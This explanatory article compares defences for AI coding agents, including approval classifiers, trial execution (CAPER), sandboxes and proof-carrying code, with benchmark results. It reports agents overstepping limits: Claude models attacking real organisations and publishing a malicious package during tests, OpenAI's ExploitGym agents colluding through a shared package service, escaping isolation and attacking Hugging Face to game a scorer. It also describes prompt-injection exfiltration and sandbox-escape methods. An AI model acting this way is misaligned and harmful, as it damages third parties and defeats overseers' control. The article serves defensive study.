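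Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. In its documentation on sandbox environments for Claude Code, Anthropic similarly calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It describes isolation as useful extra protection for unattended runs in auto mode but does not require it.

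Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that it should be compared with what people actually do, and the testers in its August study stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. This is a good argument for users who would otherwise approve everything. Many people would also miss an invented package or a chain of harmless-looking steps. But a classifier has to infer what users meant by "the old jobs", which they already know themselves. The comparison also has little bearing on whether to use a sandbox, which limits the damage whether a person or a classifier approves the command.

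Classifiers can also improve, as auto mode's did after Apollo's tests, and they catch real mistakes. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode detected the mismatch.

The two AmPermBench studies provide less clear evidence of improvement. Claude Code's classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged in the spring study and 54% in the later one, but the second figure is based on only 24 actions, of which it missed 13. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

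Between the two studies, the agent changed more than the classifier did. On the same 128 requests, it sent the classifier 91 out-of-scope actions in the first study and 24 in the second, which used a newer model. The studies counted and labelled actions differently, so the real drop may be smaller. If agents continue to overreach less often, approvers will have fewer chances to miss an out-of-scope action, even if they get no better at recognising one.

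## Does running code in isolation first give better evidence than reading it?

An approver can run a command in a sandbox and look at the result instead of guessing what it will do. This is called trial execution, and it would help with the build example from Wu and colleagues. The command `make clean && make` looks the same whether it deletes build products or source code, but a list of the deleted files shows which it deleted.

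An approver can observe what a command does to this particular project, but must still judge whether the user's request covers those effects.

### How CAPER works

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published CAPER (short for "consequence-aware permission"), which answers the first question by trial execution and leaves the second to a model. The agent works in a Docker container with the network off. Each shell command it proposes goes through five steps:

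1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container under `strace`, a tool that records a program's system calls. It holds back the output, so the agent does not see it yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output and any reading of credentials. For small text files the report includes the changed lines. It also lists what a process had read before it produced output or tried to send something.
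4. A model acting as approver receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fall within the request.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another way.

CAPER runs an allowed command only once, because it keeps the result of the trial run. When the approver blocks a command, the agent never receives the output, so any password the command printed does not enter the conversation.

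In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script included in the project whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The full recording took up 165 kilobytes, and the report took up 3.4 kilobytes. According to the report, the script had read the project's `.env` file and then tried to connect to an outside address. The approver blocked it because a dependency check doesn't need to do either.

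Auto mode's classifier never receives the results of tool calls, but CAPER's approver reads file contents and output that an attacker may have written. CAPER instructs the approver to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. Wu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the approver.

### Results on SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks that each place an agent in a software project containing a hazard. In 289 tasks, an attacker's instructions are in the project's files or in a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can take a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the other 241, the request sounds reasonable, but a README, comment or settings file indicates that carrying it out in this project would cause damage. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and their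 effects for harm. A model then looks for harm that the rules missed, and it can add to their findings but not overturn them.

Wu and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent on the 682 tasks that need only a shell. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER and in 19.7% with no approval. For the six other systems they tested, the rate ranged from 14.8% (auto mode) to 21.2% (YoloFS, a file system that lets agents undo their changes).

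Before comparing the systems, they corrected some of SABER's rules. One rule, for example, had counted a search for the text "scp" as running the copying tool of that name. They found these errors in their own runs, so the corrections could have favoured CAPER. But CAPER also did best under the original rules, with 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the other systems.

CAPER's advantage over auto mode was largest where a command's effects are hardest to tell from its text. Information leaked in 4.3% of the relevant tasks with CAPER and 18.5% with auto mode. For tasks that risked destroying data, the rates were 14.3% with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, so CAPER did no better. The text of a command often makes it clear that it will empty a database. The approver then has to decide whether the user wanted that, and can't tell from a report of the command's effects.

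Much of the drop in harm with CAPER was matched by a rise in unfinished tasks. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval and 48.6% with CAPER, while the share it safely declined or paused rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. The share that ended neither in harm nor in a safe outcome rose from 13.7% to 25.5%. SABER puts a run in this group if the agent failed, or if it gave up when there was a safe way to do the task.

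The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of approver. With no approval, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7% of tasks, 33 percentage points more than GLM-5.3-Flash.

### What the safe twins test

An approver can reach a low rate of harm by blocking nearly everything. SABER is a poor test for this because every task contains a hazard. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 projects in the test suite of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

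In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to do a routine job by running a tool in the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful code may be in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program with no source code. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, the same command and the same other files, but its tool does only the job.

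An approver that reads only the request and the command receives identical text for both twins. Apart from chance, it must block both equally often, and making it stricter raises both rates. The gap between the two rates therefore shows whether the approver has any information that separates harmful tools from harmless ones. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode, the rule-based checker CARE, and three guardrail models (TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard), which classify requests and actions as safe or unsafe.

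| Approver | Harmful command blocked | Same command blocked in the safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% |

For the five approvers that rely on text, a block was no evidence that the tool was harmful. CAPER was 86 times as likely to block a harmful tool as its harmless twin. With CAPER, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks led to harm, compared with 35.3% with YoloFS, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval.

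Wu and colleagues tested auto mode using the official Claude Code program and its own rules, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their figures do not describe the product Anthropic ships. Anthropic's usual classifier might well block more, but it would still have little basis for telling the twins apart, because the difference is in code it never receives.

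In a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the classifier, with the same agent and approver model. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The smaller gain on SABER is probably the better guide to other work, because they designed YoloFS-Ext themselves and every harm in it is a lost or overwritten file, which is easy to see in a report of file changes.

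The 1.0% of twins blocked is also a narrow measure, because it counts only the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so it must have blocked something in at least five twins.

### Predicting effects and observing them

A careful approver could also open the Makefile and follow it to the scripts it calls. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predict the effects. The approver received this prediction instead of the observed effects.

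| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reading the code prevented at least as much harm as running it. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks and could be chance. But the approver with predictions also blocked most of the harmless tools. It blocked every twin that was a compiled program, because the predicting model could not read those. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins that were a single readable script. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. So the benefit of trial execution in this experiment was that the approver could allow harmless commands with confidence.

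Seeing the code's observed effects did not make a weak approver safe. With a less capable model, it cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm with the stronger model also rose, from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came from tools that overwrote a file, because the report then listed the file as still present, with only its size changed.

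Sometimes a change in a file's size is enough to reveal a problem. In one task, `make migrate` updated a database as the user had asked but also deleted three of its tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

### Showing the effects to the agent afterwards

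*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, which also records what commands do to files but leaves the agent to judge the effects. YoloFS writes the agent's changes to separate storage, so the real files don't change until the user reviews and accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens sensitive locations such as the home directory.

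Its developers tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one, it saw that a code formatter had deleted two documentation files, went back to the snapshot and then read the script. In the other three, it accepted the damage. When a deployment script deleted `src/`, for example, the agent treated this as a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes, because they were waiting for review.

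In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent undid its changes at least once in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it never did so, 33 ended in harm. They consider this approach weaker than CAPER because the agent that chose the command also judges the result, and does so after the command has taken effect. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval (19.7%). The difference could be chance, but it fits their explanation that undoing file changes does not bring back a credential that has already been sent.

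However, Wu and colleagues reproduced only what the agent sees in YoloFS, not the prompts about sensitive files or the user's final review. The 35.3% is therefore the share of tasks in which the agent would have handed over a damaged project for review. Neither team measured how often users would then catch the damage. A deleted `src/` should be easier to notice in a list of changes than when it is caused by running `make clean`, but people who approve commands without reading them may approve the list without reading it too.

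*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Boyang Yan, 2025) describes a simpler prototype that does not judge effects. It blocks a list of dangerous commands, copies the project before running other commands that could change it, and restores the copy if a command ends with an error. This would probably rescue the source code in the build example, because compiling fails once `src/` is gone. It would not help against a tool that overwrites a file and then finishes normally.

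### Time and cost

CAPER's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as when it judged without a report. Taking snapshots, tracing and cleaning up added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, so the agent waited well over half a minute. Each task cost 1.9 cents, compared with 0.6 cents without approval, and nearly all of the difference was the price of the approver model. The effects report added less than 0.2 cents.

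These figures may not hold for a large build, because the benchmark projects are small and their commands ran for a median of only 81 milliseconds. Speed also depends on how a system saves its snapshots. Boyang Yan's prototype copied a whole project of 250 megabytes, which lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. YoloFS, which stores only what changes, read and wrote large files about as fast as an ordinary file system.

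### What one run can miss

Security companies have long run suspicious programs in sandboxes to see what they do, a method called dynamic analysis. They have found that a single run can miss a lot.

Programs also behave differently from one computer to the next. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu et al., 2021) examined 7.6 million runs of Windows programs on 5.4 million users' computers. For at least half of the malicious programs, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines. The Ramnit worm, for example, used one of its attacks only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7 where it did not already have administrator rights. Avllazagaj and colleagues advise analysts to run a sample on at least three differently configured virtual machines and to repeat the test about three weeks later. The number of actions varied six times as much for malware as for harmless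 programs, so one run probably gives better evidence about an honest mistake in a build script than about an attack.

Malware may also detect that it is being observed. In *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti ran more than 1,500 malware samples in four sandboxes, and over 400 behaved differently in at least one of them. Some of these differences came from the software installed in each sandbox, not from evasion. But the researchers, who also ran a public analysis service called Anubis, had seen malware check for Anubis's disk serial number or for `sample.exe`, the file name it gave to programs. Within seven months of Anubis's launch, someone was advertising a tool for hiding malware from it.

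Limiting network access can also reveal a sandbox. Some versions of the Cutwail spam program connected to Google's mail server and checked that it replied with the right greeting. A program inside CAPER's container could detect even more easily that it has no connection, and then do nothing harmful.

A short run may also end before malware does anything malicious, as Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Does every second count?* (2021). *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites their finding that samples execute little new code after about two minutes. This helps analysts choose a time limit, but no practical limit is long enough for code that is set to act next month. CAPER's approver has instructions to look for anything a command sets up to run later, such as a new start-up entry, but a date check inside a compiled program would not appear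 in the report.

One clean run proves little about code that acts at random. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance of harm per run is still 95%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and even those reveal little about a program that detects the sandbox.

These problems affect CAPER less than they affect malware analysts, because CAPER keeps the result of the run it observed. If the agent runs the same tool again in the container, CAPER observes that run too. The danger comes when code leaves the container, such as when the developer starts the finished program on their own computer. An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to trial execution, so CAPER's low rates of harm apply only to mistakes and to traps that do not change their behavior when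 observed.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Restoring a snapshot brings back files, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database. Boyang Yan suggests the system could instead take a compensating action, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started. That works for some actions but not for a leaked password.

CAPER avoids the problem by keeping the network off, so commands such as package installations cannot work normally in a trial. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved sites such as package registries, because whatever those sites return stays in the container and disappears with a rollback. They also suggest a proxy that records each request and answers with placeholder data. But placeholder data may make a program fail or behave differently, and the report then describes a run that would not have happened in normal use.

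CAPER also covers only shell commands. It leaves file edits to the harness because the change is visible in the edit itself. The edits to `jobs.json` that bypassed auto mode's classifier in AmPermBench would therefore have bypassed CAPER too.

Trial execution also depends on the sandbox, because the trial runs any harmful code. Wu and colleagues assume that code cannot escape the container. If a harmful command does escape during the trial, it does its damage before the approver receives the report.

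## How does isolation fail?

Code can do harm without escaping its sandbox. In several documented cases, the sandbox worked as designed, and the harm came through a connection the operator had allowed or through a program outside the sandbox that treated the agent's files as safe.

### Harm through a permitted path

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses. One of them is `api.anthropic.com`, which the product must call to work. An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could steal files through that address. The attacker had to get a malicious file into the folder that the user had shared with Claude. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them using the attacker's key. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic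 let the upload through because the address was on its approved list.

Anthropic had treated the list as a set of safe destinations. But every Anthropic customer uses the same address and can store files there, so by allowing it, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. The same applies to other shared services. If a developer lets an agent connect to a code-hosting site to download libraries, the agent may also be able to publish files there, using an account that an attacker supplies.

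CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Its example is an agent with limits on which service it could call but not on whose reservation it could act on.

Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects requests to `api.anthropic.com`. It passes on only those that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But because it runs inside the virtual machine, code that took full control of the machine might be able to get around it.

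### Code that runs before the sandbox or after it

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files take effect in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file contains a hook that runs an attacker's command. Claude Code read the settings at start-up, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran before the developer could answer. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it processes the project's settings.

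The reverse can also happen, when a program outside the sandbox uses something the agent wrote inside it. The security company Pillar Security published several such cases in July 2026. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that the agent only wrote a file in its project folder, which it had permission to do. A trusted program on the developer's computer later read the file and ran a command because of it.

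NVIDIA's rule against letting agents change their own configuration files covers part of this problem. Covering all of it is hard because a code editor, a version-control program and a build tool may each act on different files in the same folder. An operator would have to know which files each program relies on.

### Damage inside the boundary

A sandbox does not protect the files the agent needs to change. Even with Cowork's option to forbid deletion, an agent could replace the figures in a spreadsheet with wrong ones. Backups and version control protect against this better than a stronger virtual machine would, as long as the agent can't change them too.

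The damage may also outlast the session. If an injected instruction gets into the notes or instruction files that an agent keeps between sessions, restarting the virtual machine would not remove it, because those files are in a folder that the operator chose to preserve.

Users can also widen the boundary without noticing. Connecting Cowork to an email account or a company database gives the agent access to data outside the shared folder. Anthropic also moved local connectors, which link Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, so someone again has to judge whether each one is safe.

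### Faulty boundaries

Sometimes nobody knows that a boundary is missing. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

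In the tests, Claude was told to break into a fictional company and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

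These break-ins took little skill, and Claude did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. The mistaken belief in isolation probably made things worse, since Claude mistook real computers for part of the exercise. That belief does not excuse everything, because in the four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Other boundaries exist but have flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that leading models could reliably break out of containers with common misconfigurations but could not solve the hardest of the 18 escape tasks in the institute's SandboxEscapeBench. That limit lasted about two months. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved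 every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's own attack had crashed it.

The newer models could generate 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier ones, so some of the gain came from longer runs. The researchers also deliberately put known flaws in the benchmark's containers and told the model to escape. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can exploit a weak container, not how often it would escape a well-maintained one.

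A test on an ordinary virtual machine is more worrying, because nobody had planted a flaw. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. He works at the security firm Trail of Bits and counts three escapes:

1. The model found a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel and wrote an attack for it. The attack crashed the host instead of finishing, though Dinaburg had no doubt that a revised version would have worked.
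2. After he installed all available updates, it combined two flaws that the software's developers already knew about but that his version of Linux had not yet fixed.
3. After he rebuilt the virtual-machine software from its latest source code, it found three flaws that nobody had reported and combined them with a fourth that his kernel still had. It worked for about 12 hours with little help.

The test used only one computer and made escape easier in some ways. Dinaburg told the model to break out and started it on the host, and it connected to the virtual machine from there, so it may have learned things about the host that confined code could not. Still, the third result means that installing every update is not enough against a model that can find new flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg explaining that even an innocuous feature such as a display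 gives an attacker more to exploit.

Flaws also turn up in the filters around a sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported that the security start-up AIR had found a way for agents to bypass the list of approved destinations in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, and send data out.

### Isolation at scale: OpenAI's July 2026 tests

In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent had its own isolated environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could install packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that had internet access.

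In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents communicated through Artifactory, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading, so the counts are approximate.

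The agents' environments were separate, but they all used the same package service, Artifactory, which was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents noticed what others were downloading and began leaving messages in folder names. Others got Artifactory to connect to the internet for them. OpenAI's technical report concludes that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach and exploit a shared service that was connected to the internet.

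Most of this activity came from agents with unsolvable tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Isolation is more likely to fail with many agents, and an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others. Suppose that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If any do, probably only one or two will escape when the agents can't communicate, but all 1,200 can escape if they share a message board.

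The board also let agents influence each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took another agent's "GO" message as permission. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, sees the ingredients of a worm in this, meaning a program that spreads by itself between computers. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that email or shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents, as the package service did.

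Several safeguards besides separation were missing. OpenAI had turned off some of the protections it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. The monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it had improved them with hindsight.

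An alert might not have been enough. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After the agents' traffic took Artifactory down on 4 July, OpenAI revoked their credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw that OpenAI had not patched, then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

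### Isolation that people loosen or switch off

People have a reason to weaken a boundary that gets in the way of their work. According to Anthropic, one way users cause harm is by asking an agent to get around an annoying check. Some of the easiest escapes in SandboxEscapeBench rely on settings that developers may choose for convenience, such as running a container with extra privileges or letting it control Docker. Even Dinaburg, a security specialist, had turned off his kernel's protections against processor flaws, which people generally do to gain speed. The model tried to exploit this but could not do so reliably.

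Nobody has good figures on how often people switch off sandboxes, since Anthropic's figures on disabled checks cover permission prompts. But judging from the complaints in Prasakis's survey, people will probably leave a sandbox on longer if it interrupts them less, even if it is somewhat looser.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude sent its user's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. This case is different because the user had not set out to bypass anything. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that this attack worked reliably, but not how often such attacks succeed in general.

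Anthropic believes a human contractor would have followed the same script. Only the environment could have prevented the transfer, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking it whatever the user said.

Blocking the transfer works only if the user can't lift the block. Claude Code's sandbox asks the user about new network addresses, and someone who has pasted in a colleague's instructions may well approve an address in them. Keeping the credentials out is safer because it doesn't depend on the user's answer. What happened after the exercise supports Green's point about shared documents. Staff posted the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone noticed that some internal agents read those messages. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would find out if an agent picked up the prompt.

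### Can repairs keep up with more capable models?

Most of these failures had a specific cause that an engineer could remove. Anthropic delayed the reading of project settings and tied Cowork's uploads to the right account, and each change protected every user who received it. Anthropic observes that the standard components in its products, such as hypervisors and gVisor, have been dependable, while the parts it built itself have failed. It describes its test incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between the model's aims and what its developers want. Checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem.

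The objection is that more capable models find faults faster than people repair them. Dinaburg's model used known flaws until he fixed them, and then it found new ones. It also broke out through a standard component, which weakens Anthropic's observation. OpenAI's agents got around its July repairs in about a day. In late September, after publishing its plans for stronger isolation, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Green reports this as evidence that such escapes are continuing. The investigators of the July incident told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

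Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI is developing tools that regularly attack its own research systems, and Dinaburg reported the flaw he found in the virtual-machine software to its developers. A company could remove many faults from its sandbox by testing it with the strongest available model before running agents in it. But a computer can stay vulnerable even after developers deal with a flaw. Dinaburg's second escape used such flaws on a computer that had every update its supplier offered.

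How much this matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. Dinaburg told his model to escape, and OpenAI's agents were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when run with the instructions and harness that customers use. An agent fixing a web page has less reason to look for flaws in a hypervisor, although an injected instruction could lead it to do so.

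The objection is therefore strongest for capable agents that work for a long time on tasks they can't complete. Relying on one piece of software having no flaws is risky with such agents. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code, with two separate layers of network control around them, and started to isolate or replace the services that agents share. An agent would then have to find several flaws, and each failed attempt would give the monitors another chance to notice it.

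Harm through permitted paths or inside the boundary depends mainly on what the operator allows, and much less on how capable the model is. Uploading files from Cowork took no special skill, and a weak model can ruin a spreadsheet. But keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects less against a very capable model, which might escape and find them on the host. Using a host with nothing valuable on it would reduce that risk for its owner but not for everyone else, because an agent that reaches the internet can attack other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

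## Can code be proved safe enough to leave isolation?

Even a flawless sandbox only postpones the decision about whether code is safe if people intend to use that code outside it. An agent can build and test a payment program in a virtual machine, but the finished program needs access to the real customer database and bank. Someone then has to decide what evidence is enough to grant that access.

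"Isolate code until proven otherwise" could require a proof that the code does no harm at all, which would need an exact definition of harm. It could also mean, more modestly, that a proof of one property lets the operator remove one limit. For example, a program that provably never writes outside its folder no longer needs a folder limit, but it still needs a network limit. The systems that use proofs in practice work in this second way.

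### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can identify viruses without ever making a mistake. Cohen counted a program as a virus if it infects other programs, which means changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. The argument assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that D is a program that can examine any other program and always correctly answers whether it is a virus.
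2. Write a new program, CV, that contains D and applies it to CV's own code. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
3. Suppose D answers "virus". Then CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. Suppose D answers "not a virus". Then CV infects a program, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer either way, so it cannot exist. The same argument works if CV deletes the user's files instead of infecting a program, so a perfect detector of destructive code cannot exist either.

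Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, but a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, even meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a compiler does something harmful depends on the code it receives, so judging its behaviour perfectly would require judging that code perfectly too.

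Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1951. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. It is easy to check, for example, whether a script contains the word "delete".

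Behaviour is harder to check. For any program P, someone could write a program Q that first runs P without access to files and then deletes `report.txt`. Q deletes the file only if P finishes. A perfect detector of file deletion could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

### What a checker can still do

These results rule out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the problem is still not hopeless and that people should look for solutions that work well in practice.

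A checker can answer "unknown", and the operator can treat that as a refusal. Such a checker never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects some safe ones. Cohen was willing to stop some harmless programs and miss some viruses in order to catch most viruses. An approver such as auto mode's classifier involves the same compromise.

Another way is to restrict the programming language. If a language has no instruction for opening a file, no program written in it can open one by itself, and nobody has to analyse the program to know this. A sandbox imposes a similar restriction from outside the program. If CV runs where it cannot change other programs, it cannot infect them, whatever D returns.

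By Rice's theorem, no single method works for every program, but an author can write a particular program so that a property of it is easy to prove, and then supply the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to code that runs inside an operating system's kernel. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described it as a general method for running programs from untrusted sources:

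1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. For example, the policy may list the memory that a program can read and write.
2. The author writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish. This stops the author from sending a valid proof about some other program.
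4. A small checker on the host verifies each step of the proof.
5. If every step is valid, the host runs the program without checking its memory accesses again. Otherwise it refuses to run it.

Finding a proof can take a long time, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the host does not need to trust the author or the tool that found the proof. Unlike a code signature, the proof is about what the program does. If someone tampers with proof-carrying code on its way to the host, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

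The host still has to trust the policy and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a checker written as a small C program, without libraries, so that people could examine even its machine code. This design follows the principle of economy of mechanism, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, for example to process network traffic. An error there could compromise the whole computer, so a checker called the eBPF verifier examines each program before the kernel loads it. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier follows every path through a program and accepts it only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input.

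The verifier rejects some safe programs because it tracks each value separately. In one example, a program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first uses *u* bytes, the second may use at most 800 − *u*, so the two can never go past byte 800. The verifier records that *u* and 800 − *u* each lie between 0 and 800, but not that they add up to 800. It therefore calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

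Two research projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, use proofs to get such programs accepted. Suppose that *P* describes the conditions under which the program reaches the doubtful instruction, and *C* states that the instruction is safe. The kernel generates the formula *P* ∧ ¬*C*, which means that the program reaches the instruction and the instruction is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that no input can make this formula true. For the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, treats the instruction as safe. This method lets the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

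The proof checker was the weak point. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the proof author's conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept any unsafe program.

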